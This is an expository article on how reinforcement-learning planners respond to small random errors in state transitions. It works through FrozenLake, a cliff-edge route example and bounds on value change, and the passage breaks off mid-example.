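# Robustness of reinforcement-learning planners to random local errors in state transitions

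## Planners, simulators and local transition noise

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Some reinforcement-learning systems plan, which means they use a model of their surroundings to predict the result of each action before taking it. The model may be a table of probabilities or a program that simulates the surroundings, and either can be wrong.

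One simple error is a small random displacement, where the real system occasionally ends up in a state close to the one the model predicted. For example, a wheeled robot stops a few centimetres to the left of its target, or a playing piece lands on the next square. Such errors shift a planner's expected return and can change which course of action is best. How much they matter depends on the states near the predicted one.

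### A small grid as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A small game called FrozenLake contains all of its parts. It belongs to Gymnasium, a library of test problems for reinforcement learning, and the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page sets out its rules. A player crosses sixteen squares from the start (S) to the goal (G) over ice (F), avoiding the holes (H):

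```
S F F F      0   1   2   3
F H F H      4   5   6   7
F F F H      8   9  10  11
H F F G     12  13  14  15
```

The state is the player's square, numbered as on the right. The actions are left, down, right and up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other square gives 0. An episode ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 steps.

The transition kernel P gives, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. When the ice is not slippery, each action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1. For example, moving right from square 8 always leads to square 9. A move against the edge leaves the player in place.

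A policy π assigns an action to each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step it takes to arrive. The value V^π(s) is the discounted reward that π collects on average from s onward, and the action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the player takes action a first and follows π afterwards. For the best policy, written without the superscript, the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

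Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′) + γ V(s′) ],  V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

Here r(s′) is the reward for landing on s′, and V is 0 once the episode is over. (The step limit plays no part in what follows.)

Value iteration solves this equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side for all squares at once. With γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives square 14, next to the goal, a value of 1. The next three sweeps give 0.9 to squares 10 and 13, 0.81 to squares 6 and 9, and 0.729 to squares 2 and 8. The start gets 0.59 on the sixth sweep, because the shortest safe route takes six moves. The best action in each square is the one with the largest Q.

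### What a planner does with its model

Value iteration needs the whole kernel as a table, but many planners need only a simulator that returns one random next state per query. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls these distribution models and sample models, and repeats Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook definition of planning as any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model by the access it gives. A planner can return to the same state and try another action, as often as needed and in any order, whereas a system that learns by trial has to continue from the state its last action led to. They also reserve the word "planning" for methods that store a solution only for some of the states, such as those around the current one. The wider textbook sense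 is more useful here, since a wrong model can cause errors in value iteration as easily as in a search from one state.

Noise affects planners and trial-and-error learners quite differently. A trial-and-error learner on slippery ice slips while it learns, so its value estimates reflect the slips even if nobody has described them, whereas a planner's estimates reflect only the slips in its model.

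That model is called the nominal model. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the MDP framework assumes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities, which is often unavailable in practice. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, drop this assumption. Their planner can query only an approximate simulator, which may have been estimated from limited data, while the real system follows different transition probabilities.

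### The noisy kernel

Local transition noise keeps the nominal move and adds a chance of displacement at the end of it. Each state s has a neighbourhood B(s), the set of states that a single displacement can reach. Let N be the operation that replaces the value of a function f at s by its average over the neighbourhood:

(Nf)(s) = (1 / |B(s)|) × the sum of f(u) over all u in B(s)

Read as a table, N gives every state in B(s) the probability 1/|B(s)|. With noise rate ε, the noisy kernel is

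P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εPN

The product PN represents a nominal move followed by a jump to a random neighbour of the landing state. The neighbour is drawn independently at each step.

Suppose an agent on the lake moves right from square 8, where ε is 0.04 and a square's neighbourhood is the squares that share an edge with it. The nominal row gives square 9 probability 1. Square 9 has four neighbours (5, 8, 10 and 13), so PN gives each of them probability 1/4. Mixing the two rows gives 0.96 for square 9 and 0.04 × 1/4 = 0.01 for each neighbour. Square 5 is a hole, so a move that was safe now has a 1% chance of ending the game.

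The same row gives the effect on the action value. Suppose for simplicity that noise can affect only this move, so the noise-free values hold afterwards. The neighbours of square 9 have values 0, 0.729, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.632, against 0.81 for square 9 itself. Q(8, right) therefore falls by γε(0.81 − 0.632) = 0.0064, from 0.729 to about 0.723. Two of the four displacements help the player, since squares 10 and 13 are closer to the goal, but the loss from landing in the hole is larger than their combined gain. The effect depends on the gap between the value of a state and the average value of its neighbours. If the two are equal, a displacement causes no expected loss.

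Some conventions affect the numbers. If the neighbourhood has five squares including the landing square itself, a noise rate of 0.04 displaces the player only 3.2% of the time. At the edge of the grid, N here averages over the squares that exist, but it could instead move a draw from outside the grid to the nearest square. The formula applies only while the episode is running, so a player who is already in a hole stays there. Noise can still displace a step into the goal. "Right" from square 14 ends in hole 11 or back on square 14 with probability 0.02 each.

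### Random actions, sideways slip and rings

Many experiments instead put the noise on the action, so that with probability ε the system executes one of the four actions at random. The player then makes one wrong move, whereas local transition noise adds an extra move after the right one. Away from the edges, these two errors never put the player on the same square. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, one move always changes the colour of the player's square and two moves always restore it.

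The two kinds of noise are the same if the intended action leaves the player where it is, as a "wait" action would, because the landing square is then the current square. They are the same in every case if the experimenter centres the four-square neighbourhood on the current square instead of the landing square and treats the edges in the same way.

FrozenLake's own slip is a random action that never moves the player backwards. The player moves in the intended direction with a probability called the success rate, and otherwise moves at right angles to it, with either side equally likely. The default success rate is 1/3, so "left" moves the player left, up or down with probability 1/3 each. At a success rate of 3/4, "up" moves the player up with probability 3/4 and left or right with probability 1/8 each. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same pattern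 with 80% for the intended direction and 10% for each side.

Seen from the intended square, a sideways slip ends diagonally behind it, and where "behind" lies depends on the direction of travel. N depends only on the landing square, so no choice of N reproduces FrozenLake's slip exactly. For "right" from square 8, with ε = 0.04 and a success rate of 0.96, the rows come out as follows:

| Kernel | 4 | 5 (hole) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 (hole) | 13 |
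|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random neighbour of the landing square | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random action | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Sideways slip | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The random neighbour and the random action carry the same 1% risk of a fall, but into different holes. With random actions, the risk at square 8 is the same whether the player chooses left, up or right, because hole 12 is next to that square, whereas with local transition noise the risk depends on where the player is heading.

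A wider kind of slip comes from Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, who wanted many possible next states for testing a tree-search planner. They surround the current cell with rings. Ring d holds the cells that a chess king would need d moves to reach, 8d of them if no edge is in the way. The intended cell receives probability 1 − p_slip, and rings 1 to k share the remainder. The share of ring d is

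q_d = β^(d−1) / (1 + β + … + β^(k−1))

and the cells of a ring divide its share equally. A β below 1 concentrates the slip close to the player. With p_slip = 0.2, k = 2 and β = 1, each ring gets 0.1, so each of the 8 inner cells receives 0.0125 and each of the 16 outer cells 0.00625. The intended cell is itself in the inner ring and ends up with 0.8125. Draws from outside the grid go to the nearest valid cell, and a slip that would cross an adjacent hole ends in the hole.

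Because the rings surround the current cell, the slip part of the transition row is the same for all four actions. In a single Bellman update, it adds the same amount to each action value, so it doesn't change their ranking if future values are fixed. Ring slip can change the best action only by changing the values of later states. Noise around the landing state can also change it directly, because the surrounding states differ between actions.

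### Disturbances that resemble local transition noise

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) classifies disturbances by whether they affect the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. It also distinguishes random disturbances from adversarial ones, shifts in internal parameters and external changes such as wind. In these terms, local transition noise is a random disturbance of the environment. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark built on Atari games, classifies randomness by whether it depends on the agent's action and puts drift over time in a separate class. P_ε does not drift because ε and N stay fixed.

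*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) uses "sticky" actions, in which the game repeats the player's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step instead of executing the new one. The next state therefore depends partly on the previous action, which has to be included in the state to write the dynamics as a transition kernel. The player also knows in advance which action might be repeated. In Q\*bert, where one wrong jump off a pyramid costs a life, the player can stop moving before reaching the edge and will then probably stay on. A uniformly random action gives no such warning and can send the player off when it is at the edge.

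Sticky actions were meant to expose programs that had in effect memorised a sequence of moves. One such program, the Brute, stores whole histories of play and follows the best one it has found. After 50 million frames of the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points without stickiness and 308 with it. DQN, a neural network that learns action values from the screen, averaged 3,501 without stickiness and 3,123 with it. Both programs trained with the stickiness they faced, so the comparison shows how badly a fixed sequence of moves tolerates small disturbances, but it does not test planners whose model omits those disturbances.

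When an observation is misread, the player stands on square 9 while the sensor reports square 10. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) model such errors with the probability T(y | x) of measuring y when the true state is x, and leave the transitions undisturbed. They prove that a policy that behaves the same way in every state loses nothing to this noise, because a misreading cannot change its choice. A local transition error can harm even that policy, because it changes the system's actual state. However, a planner under local transition noise has the advantage that it can observe where it landed and respond.

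Wrong friction or mass in a simulator produces a persistent error. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. They call this uncertainty epistemic because it reflects missing knowledge, and weighing the car reduces it. The variation that remains when the same car repeats the same manoeuvre is aleatoric, and more data will not remove it. If the car is heavier than the model assumes, every acceleration falls short and the errors accumulate, whereas independent displacements partly cancel. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, use errors that are random but stay fixed during each game. Before each game, they add Gaussian noise to the entries of its whole transition table, which can create transitions between states that are far apart.

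An adversary that chose the displacement, with the same 4% probability at square 9, would always pick the hole. Q(8, right) would then fall to 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.81 = 0.70, a loss more than four times as large as under random displacement. Robust planners guard against such an adversary by assuming the worst kernel in an uncertainty set, the set of kernels they treat as possible.

### Known noise and model mismatch

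P_ε is an ordinary transition kernel. If the nominal model includes the noise, with the correct ε and neighbourhoods, the planner can solve the Bellman equation for P_ε and obtain an optimal policy for the noisy system. No robust method can improve on that policy's expected return. Model mismatch arises when the planner uses P, or the wrong noise rate, while the system follows P_ε.

The two situations have separate costs. Write V_P for the best value under P and V_ε for the best value under P_ε. Let π be the policy that is optimal under P, and V_ε^π the value it earns in the noisy system. Then

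V_P − V_ε^π = (V_P − V_ε) + (V_ε − V_ε^π)

The difference V_P − V_ε is the loss due to the noise itself, which occurs even when the planner has a perfect model. It can be negative if displacements tend to help. The difference V_ε − V_ε^π is the loss from leaving the noise out of the model, and it is never negative. An experimenter who turns on the noise and reports only the drop in score has measured the sum of the two, and cannot tell from it whether a better model would have helped.

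Massas and Indelman use one slip probability for the lake environment, p_true, and another for the planner's model, p_slip. In their main comparison, p_true stays at 0.05 while p_slip runs from 0.01 to 0.6, so only the error in the model varies. Most of that range overstates the noise, so the comparison mainly concerns planners that expect too much slipping, whereas a planner with a noise-free model expects too little. A planner that does not know the slip rate, ε, faces what Badings and colleagues call a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Counting slips improves its estimate of ε but does not prevent further slips.

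Shazman and colleagues measure mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. For the row computed above, it is ½ × (0.04 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.04, which equals the noise rate. The two are equal whenever the nominal move is certain and the landing state lies outside its own neighbourhood. Omitting a noise rate of 1% then leaves a row of the nominal kernel only 0.01 away from the true one, whether the omitted probability leads to ice or to a hole.

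## A worked example: when the shortest route stops being the best

Whether a planner can safely ignore a small noise rate depends on what lies beside its route. In an example from the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent crosses a grid from one end of a cliff to the other, and the shortest route runs along the edge. Each step has a reward of −1. Stepping off the edge has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. If a fall ends the episode instead, the expected return of the shortest route has a simple formula.

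### Two routes past a cliff

```
second row   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
edge row     S  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  G
cliff        #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The short route follows the edge row from S to G in 10 steps. The long route goes up one row, 10 squares to the right and back down, which takes 12 steps. Each step has a penalty of 1, and a fall adds a penalty of C. The planner minimizes the expected total penalty, without discounting.

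The grid has local transition noise with a four-square neighbourhood. Each square in the edge row has one neighbour in the cliff, so each step there has a fall probability of p = ε/4. A single displacement from the second row cannot reach the cliff.

Two simplifications keep the calculation short. The first is that displacements that do not end in a fall add no steps. This is nearly true, because a push forwards saves a step, a push backwards wastes one, and a push away from the cliff is rare and wastes at most one. The second is that the ends of the long route are safe, although its last step lands beside the cliff.

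The agent takes its first step for certain, its second with probability 1 − p, its third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of steps is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^9 = (1 − (1 − p)^10) / p

The agent falls somewhere along the way with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10 and then pays C. Adding the two parts gives the expected cost J of each route:

J_short = (1 − (1 − p)^10)(1/p + C),  J_long = 12

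Without noise, the short route costs 10. For C = 100, its expected cost reaches 12 when p is about 0.0021, which corresponds to a noise rate of about 0.85%. At that rate, the agent falls in 2.1% of its attempts, which adds 2.1 to the expected cost, while the falls cut the average number of steps from 10 to 9.9. At higher noise rates, the long route is better, but a planner with a noise-free model still calculates a cost of 10 for the short route and walks along the edge. For C = 20, the threshold is a noise rate of about 5.5%.

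These figures count all ten steps of the short route as exposed. If its last step is safe too, the threshold for C = 100 rises to 0.94%.

### What moves the threshold

For a short route of n steps and a small p, the formula reduces to

J_short ≈ n + np(C − (n − 1)/2)

The term (n − 1)/2 is the average number of steps that a fall saves by ending the episode early. If the detour takes d extra steps, the two routes cost the same at a noise rate of about

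ε* ≈ 4d / [n(C − (n − 1)/2)]

The threshold is therefore low when falls are expensive, the exposed stretch is long and the detour is short. The exact formula gives these thresholds for a detour of two extra steps:

| Cost of a fall | 5 exposed steps | 10 exposed steps | 20 exposed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.85% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

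The columns also apply to an agent that is already partway along the edge row. At a noise rate of 1% and C = 100, an agent at the start should take the detour, but an agent with five steps left should stay on the edge row.

If C is below 4.5, a fall on the 10-step route removes more penalty than it adds, so a little noise lowers the expected penalty of the edge route. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives a similar case on a 3×4 grid with two exits, worth +1 and −1. When the penalty per step exceeds 1.6284, the best policy in most squares is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit.

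In the textbook version, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so it has to make another attempt. This divides J_short by (1 − p)^10, the probability of completing the route without a fall. The threshold drops from 0.85% to 0.75% for C = 100 and from 5.5% to 3.0% for C = 20. The change is larger for C = 20 because the repeated steps make up a larger share of the total loss from a fall.

The shortest route can stay best under far more noise when falls carry a small penalty and the exposed stretch is short. In the 3×3 grid of *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), each step has a cost of 10, the short route takes four steps and the safe route takes six. The short route crosses one slippery square, where the agent falls with probability 0.2, incurs a penalty of 30 and starts again. If the penalty is added to the cost of the step, a fall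 probability of q gives the short route an expected cost of (40 + 10q)/(1 − q). That is 52.5 at q = 0.2, compared with 60 for the safe route. The short route remains better until q reaches 2/7, or about 29%.

Enlarging the neighbourhood can lower or raise the threshold. If a displacement can also be diagonal, three of the eight neighbours of an edge square are in the cliff, and the threshold for C = 100 falls from 0.85% to 0.56%. If a displacement can reach any of the 24 other squares in a 5×5 block, and the cliff is at least two rows deep, ten of the squares within reach of an edge square are in the cliff. A detour protects the agent only if it leads further from the cliff than a displacement can reach, and the long route no longer does, because five of the 24 squares around each square of the second row are also in the cliff. With ten exposed steps on each route, the threshold rises to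 about 1.0%.

### The same switch in published examples

Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, imagines a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, but the spider sways at random, so the risk of falling into the water makes the walk around the lake the better choice. *Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control in Cluttered Environment* (2016) simulates a robot with a similar choice. The robot goes straight through a narrow gap when the noise is low and makes a detour when the noise is high.

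Noise in only some states can change which route is best. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), an agent walks past a cliff on a 4×12 grid in varying weather. The short route is comparatively safe in clear weather, but ice on six squares near the edge often makes a route through the upper rows better.

*A Model for Optimal Human Navigation with Stochastic Effects* (2020) compares walking routes on terrain with and without a dangerous drop. On an artificial landscape, the best routes are similar at different noise levels. On the way down El Capitan, a rock formation with a very steep face, small changes in the noise noticeably alter the best route.

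*On-Policy Learning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives an example in which random actions change the best move. Its learner, SARSA, sometimes explores by acting at random and includes those moves in its value estimates. In one state, going up is worth 23.28 and going right 19.48 if the agent never explores. With 10% exploration the values are 13.95 and 13.04, and with 20% they are 7.90 and 9.27. The best first move therefore changes from up to right somewhere between 10% and 20%. These rates are much higher than those in the cliff example, but the two are not directly comparable because these come from a different grid and refer to random actions.

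### Noise that leaves the agent in place

Noise does not always favour a detour. An agent may sometimes fail to move, like a robot whose wheels spin on the spot. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that such failures do not change the best policy for a maze if they are equally likely everywhere.

In the maze, each action costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal, and there is no discounting. Without noise, an action in state s always leads to the same next state s′. With noise, the agent stays in s with probability α and moves to s′ with probability 1 − α, where α is less than 1. The lemma is that a policy that is optimal without the noise is also optimal with it.

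For the proof, let J(s) be the expected cost from s. One step costs 1, after which the agent is either still in s or in s′:

J(s) = 1 + αJ(s) + (1 − α)J(s′)

Moving αJ(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − α gives

J(s) = 1/(1 − α) + J(s′)

This is the equation for the maze without noise, except that each step costs 1/(1 − α) instead of 1. Multiplying every step's cost by the same positive number scales every policy's total cost equally, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. At α = 0.2, for example, a 10-step route costs 12.5 and a 12-step route costs 15. The planner's cost estimate is wrong by a quarter, but it still chooses the right route.

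The result depends on α being equal everywhere. If the agent can fail to move only on the 10-step route, that route takes 10/(1 − α) time steps on average, and the 12-step route becomes better once α exceeds 1/6.

*Optimal Navigation in Stochastic and Disordered Gridworlds* (Bilaï Biloa and Pierre-Louis, 2026) studies unequal delays on a larger scale, using simulations of a particle that moves at random over a 65×65 grid while a force pushes it in a chosen direction. Some squares are traps, which hold the particle longer than other squares. The best policy minimises the average time to reach a target. When the force is weak, a single trap changes the best direction across much of the grid, but when it is strong, many routes are about equally good and a trap affects the choice between them only nearby.

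Under weak steering, the policy changes most when traps are rare. As more squares become traps, the delays become more alike again and the policy moves back towards the one for a grid without traps. Bilaï Biloa and Pierre-Louis also consider an agent that does not know where the traps are. For this agent, the expected delay is the same on every square, so its best policy is the one for a grid without traps. This matches the result of Mansour and colleagues.

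Discounting is another way to break the lemma, because a delay then makes later rewards worth less. Suppose each attempt gives a reward r, whether or not the agent moves. The value equation is

V(s) = r + γ[αV(s) + (1 − α)V(s′)]

and solving for V(s) gives

V(s) = r/(1 − γα) + [γ(1 − α)/(1 − γα)] V(s′)

The noise therefore replaces the discount factor γ with γ(1 − α)/(1 − γα), which is smaller than γ whenever γ is below 1. The same factor appears if the agent receives a reward only on arrival. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, the new factor is about 0.878.

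This can change the best policy when the agent chooses between rewards. Suppose one goal is two steps away and worth 5, and another is eight steps away and worth 10. Discounted for the six extra steps, the distant reward is worth 10 × 0.9^6 = 5.3 without noise, so the agent should choose it. With noise, it is worth 10 × 0.878^6 = 4.6, so the near goal is better. In a maze with a single goal and no other rewards, the shortest route is still the best one under a lower discount factor.

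### Noise that averages out

Local transition noise can also leave the best policy unchanged. A displacement causes no expected loss when the value of the intended landing state equals the average value over its neighbourhood. If this holds for every such state, the noise-free values also solve the Bellman equation for the noisy system, so the best policy stays the same.

Most of an open grid meets this condition. Suppose each step costs 1, there are no obstacles and the edges are far away. The cost of reaching the goal is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the agent and the goal. On a typical square, two of the four neighbours are one step closer to the goal and two are one step further away, so the neighbours' average cost equals the cost of the square itself.

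The exceptions are the goal itself and the squares in its row or column. From a square in the goal's row or column, only one neighbour is closer to the goal and three are further away, so the neighbours' average distance to the goal is half a step greater than the square's own. Each landing on such a square adds about ε/2 to the expected number of steps. If the goal is five squares up and five to the right, an agent that first goes all the way right lands in the goal's column five times before reaching the goal. An agent that alternates between the two directions lands in the goal's row or column only once. The alternating route is therefore shorter by about 2ε steps on average, or 0.02 of a step at a noise rate of 1%. The noise changes the best action in some states, but an agent that ignores it takes barely more steps on average.

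A similar result holds for continuous movement. Kappen considers an object whose position responds linearly to steering, with penalties that grow with the square of the steering effort and of the final distance from a target. Noise raises the expected penalty but does not appear in the formula for the best steering. If x is the distance from the target and noise moves the object by h in either direction with equal probability, the expected squared distance is the average of (x + h)² and (x − h)², which is x² + h². The h² term does not depend on x, so it does not affect which position is best. This does not hold near a cliff, where a push towards the edge raises the expected penalty far more than a push away lowers it.

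### Steering into a wall

Noise can also make an apparently pointless action the best one. In FrozenLake, the default slip sends the player sideways two times out of three. Square 4 has the edge of the grid on its left and hole 5 on its right. A player who chooses "down", toward the goal, has a 1/3 chance of sliding into the hole. A player who chooses "left", into the edge, either stays on square 4 or slides up to square 0 or down to square 8, none of which is a hole.

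With γ = 0.9, value iteration gives "left" a value of 0.092 in square 4, compared with 0.071 for "down", 0.064 for "right" and 0.048 for "up". In square 14, next to the goal, the best action is also to steer into the edge, this time with "down". Both "down" and "right" reach the goal with probability 1/3. But "right" can also slide the player up to square 10, whereas "down" can slide the player left to square 13, which has a higher value. "Down" is therefore worth 0.639 and "right" 0.615.

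A player who falls on this map loses only the chance to reach the goal. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an 8×8 lake where falling into a hole gives a reward of −1 and running out of time gives 0. These rewards make waiting against a wall even more attractive than a risky move.

If each step carries a penalty, the agent has to weigh delay against risk. Gao's grid has a square between a wall and the −1 exit. An action there moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1 each. Moving straight towards the row with the good exit carries a 10% risk of slipping into the −1 exit. Steering into the wall avoids that risk, but each attempt has only a 0.2 probability of moving the agent off the square, so leaving takes five attempts on average. For the same grid with a step penalty of 0.04,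 Hahsler computed in *MDP* a value of 0.700 for the direct move and 0.681 for steering into the wall. According to Gao, steering into the wall becomes the better choice when the step penalty is below 0.0221.

This trick relies on sideways slip. Under local transition noise, a player who steers into the edge from square 4 would land back on square 4, but the noise could then move them to a neighbouring square, including hole 5. The wall would not prevent this.

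### Missing the destination by one step

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) tests a planner under noise that exactly fits the definition of local transition noise. The agent is on a ring of 14 states and can move left, move right or stay. It lands one state to the left of its intended destination with probability α, and one state to the right with probability α, so the noise rate is 2α and the neighbourhood is the two states next to the destination. Each state has its own reward, and the ring has zones of high, medium and low risk.

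The planner has a parameter β that sets how cautious it is. As β approaches 0, the planner maximises ordinary expected return, while larger values give more weight to bad outcomes. Zhang and colleagues computed the best policies for α = 0.01 and α = 0.15, which correspond to noise rates of 2% and 30%.

At β = 1, the agent settles in the medium-risk zone when α is 0.01 and in the low-risk zone when α is 0.15. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it heads for the state with the largest reward, which is in the high-risk zone, and stays there. Raising α to 0.15 gives a policy with three resting states, and the agent's position determines which one it heads for.

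β is the same before and after each of these changes, so the noise must cause them. The changes do not require strong caution either, since the policy for α = 0.15 has the same three resting states at β = 0.01, which is close to ordinary expected return. The experiment does not locate the threshold because it tests no noise rates between 2% and 30%.

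## Why values change gradually while the best policy changes abruptly

Near the cliff, the expected return of each route changes smoothly with the noise rate ε, but the best route switches at a single point. The same pattern appears in any problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Each policy's value, plotted against ε, is a continuous curve. The best value at each ε is the height of the highest curve, so it also changes gradually. The best policy is the one with the highest curve, and it changes abruptly where another policy's curve crosses above it.

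### The change in one policy's value

Take a fixed policy, and let P and P_ε be its transition tables without and with noise. Suppose the expected reward r of a step depends only on the current state and action, so that noise cannot alter it directly. The policy's values then satisfy

V = r + γPV,  V_ε = r + γP_εV_ε

The noisy table is P_ε = P + εP(N − I), where I is the identity, which leaves every function as it is. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

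V_ε − V = γP_ε(V_ε − V) + γεP(N − I)V

and solving for the difference gives

V_ε − V = γε(I − γP_ε)^(-1) P(N − I)V

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term (N − I)V is the average value of a state's neighbours minus the state's own value, which is the expected gain or loss from a displacement there. P averages this over the states where the next move may land. The factor ε is the probability of a displacement, and γ appears because the displacement affects rewards only from the next step on. The inverse (I − γP_ε)^(-1) equals I + γP_ε + γ²P_ε² + …, which gives the expected number of visits to each state in the noisy system, with later visits discounted.

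The formula is exact for every noise rate. For small ε, the visit counts are almost the same as without noise, so the value changes nearly in proportion to ε. If the reward depends on the landing state, as in FrozenLake, r + γV replaces γV on the right-hand side.

Suppose an agent drives along an endless road for a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A displacement puts it on the shoulder, where the next step gives a reward of only 0.5 and leads back to the road. The shoulder therefore has a value of 99.5, so each displacement reduces the value by 0.5. A noise rate of 1% lowers the policy's value by 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.495.

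If there is a ravine beside the road instead of a shoulder, and the agent can never leave it or earn anything there, a displaced agent loses all 100. The agent can fall only once, which reduces its expected discounted number of steps on the road to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. The value falls by 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 × 50.25 = 49.75. The loss is a hundred times as large as with the shoulder, at the same noise rate.

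### How large the change can be

Let D be the largest difference, in either direction, between a state's value and the average value of its neighbourhood. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

|V_ε − V| ≤ γεD/(1 − γ)

The road with a shoulder reaches this limit exactly, because every landing loses the same 0.5.

How tight the bound is depends on how precisely D is known. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, all values lie between 0 and 100, so D could be as large as 100. At a noise rate of 1%, the bound is then 99, which is too loose to be useful because two values can never differ by more than 100. If D is 0.5, the bound at the same noise rate is about 0.5.

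A separate argument gives the worst case when only the noise rate is known. Run the system with and without noise side by side, using the same random draws, until the first displacement. It comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and afterwards the two systems' returns can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Discounting and adding over all t gives

|V_ε − V| ≤ γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

For the same numbers this is 49.75, the loss at the ravine. So a planner without information about the neighbourhoods cannot rule out that 1% noise halves the value of its policy.

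Researchers usually bound the effect of such errors with the simulation lemma, which limits how much a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in the real system. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this limit grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original limit is quite loose and becomes vacuous at the large discount factors commonly used. It also derives the tightest possible version.

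The bound with D also holds for the best value, even if the best policy changes. Let B be the largest difference between the best values with and without noise. For any action, noise on the next move changes the expected next value by at most εD, and the values differ by at most B. Hence B ≤ γ(εD + B), so B ≤ γεD/(1 − γ). This bound is a special case of a theorem for general errors in the transition kernel, proved in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024). The planner has already computed the noise-free optimal value function, and one extra sweep over that table gives D and identifies the states that determine it.

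### When nearby states have similar values

Robots move through continuous space, so a planner cannot check every state. The usual substitute is to assume that the value function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the values of two states at distance d differ by at most Ld for some constant L. If no displacement is longer than δ, then D is at most Lδ.

In their second bound, Zhou and colleagues measure model error by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one transition row into the other. For local transition noise this distance is at most εδ, so the bound on the change in the best value becomes γLεδ/(1 − γ). This bound is small if displacements are either rare or short, whereas total variation distance does not depend on their length.

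The constant L depends on how rewards and transitions vary between states. Suppose the rewards of two states at distance d differ by at most ℓd, and the same action takes the two states to places at most Kd apart on average. An agent that starts at distance d from another and copies its actions loses at most ℓd on the first step, γKℓd on the second, and so on. The sum gives

L = ℓ/(1 − γK), provided that γK < 1

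These are the conditions that Zhou and colleagues set for a "Wasserstein regular" problem.

For example, suppose a robot's reward falls by 0.1 for each metre it is from its path, and two nearby robots stay the same distance apart when they take the same action (K = 1). With γ = 0.99, L is 10 per metre, so displacements of up to 5 cm give a D of at most 0.5. If each step brings nearby robots 10% closer, L falls to 0.92 and D to 0.046. If each step pushes them 2% further apart, γK is just above 1 and the argument gives no bound.

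At a cliff, K has no finite value. Two robots that start a centimetre apart can take the same step and end up several metres apart, one still on the ledge and the other below it. Halving the initial distance does not reduce the final distance. Contact between objects causes the same problem. A gripper that is a millimetre off may knock a cup over instead of grasping it, and a peg may hit the rim of a hole instead of sliding in.

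L is always finite on a grid, because there are only finitely many pairs of squares, but a single cliff can make L very large. On the edge row of the worked example with C = 100, a square's neighbours are on average about 25 steps worse than the square, compared with at most one step on open ground. A bound based on the largest difference applies the cliff-edge difference to every square. The exact formula weights each square by its expected number of visits, so it gives a small change for any policy that stays away from the edge.

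Shortening displacements does not always make them harmless. Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, give an example in which the state is a number between −1 and 1. At every step, the agent chooses −1 or 1 and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between its choice and the state. From −1 or 1, the system jumps to one of those two points at random. From anywhere else, it goes to 0 and stays there. The agent sees the state, so if the system starts at −1 or 1, the agent can always match the state and avoid any penalty.

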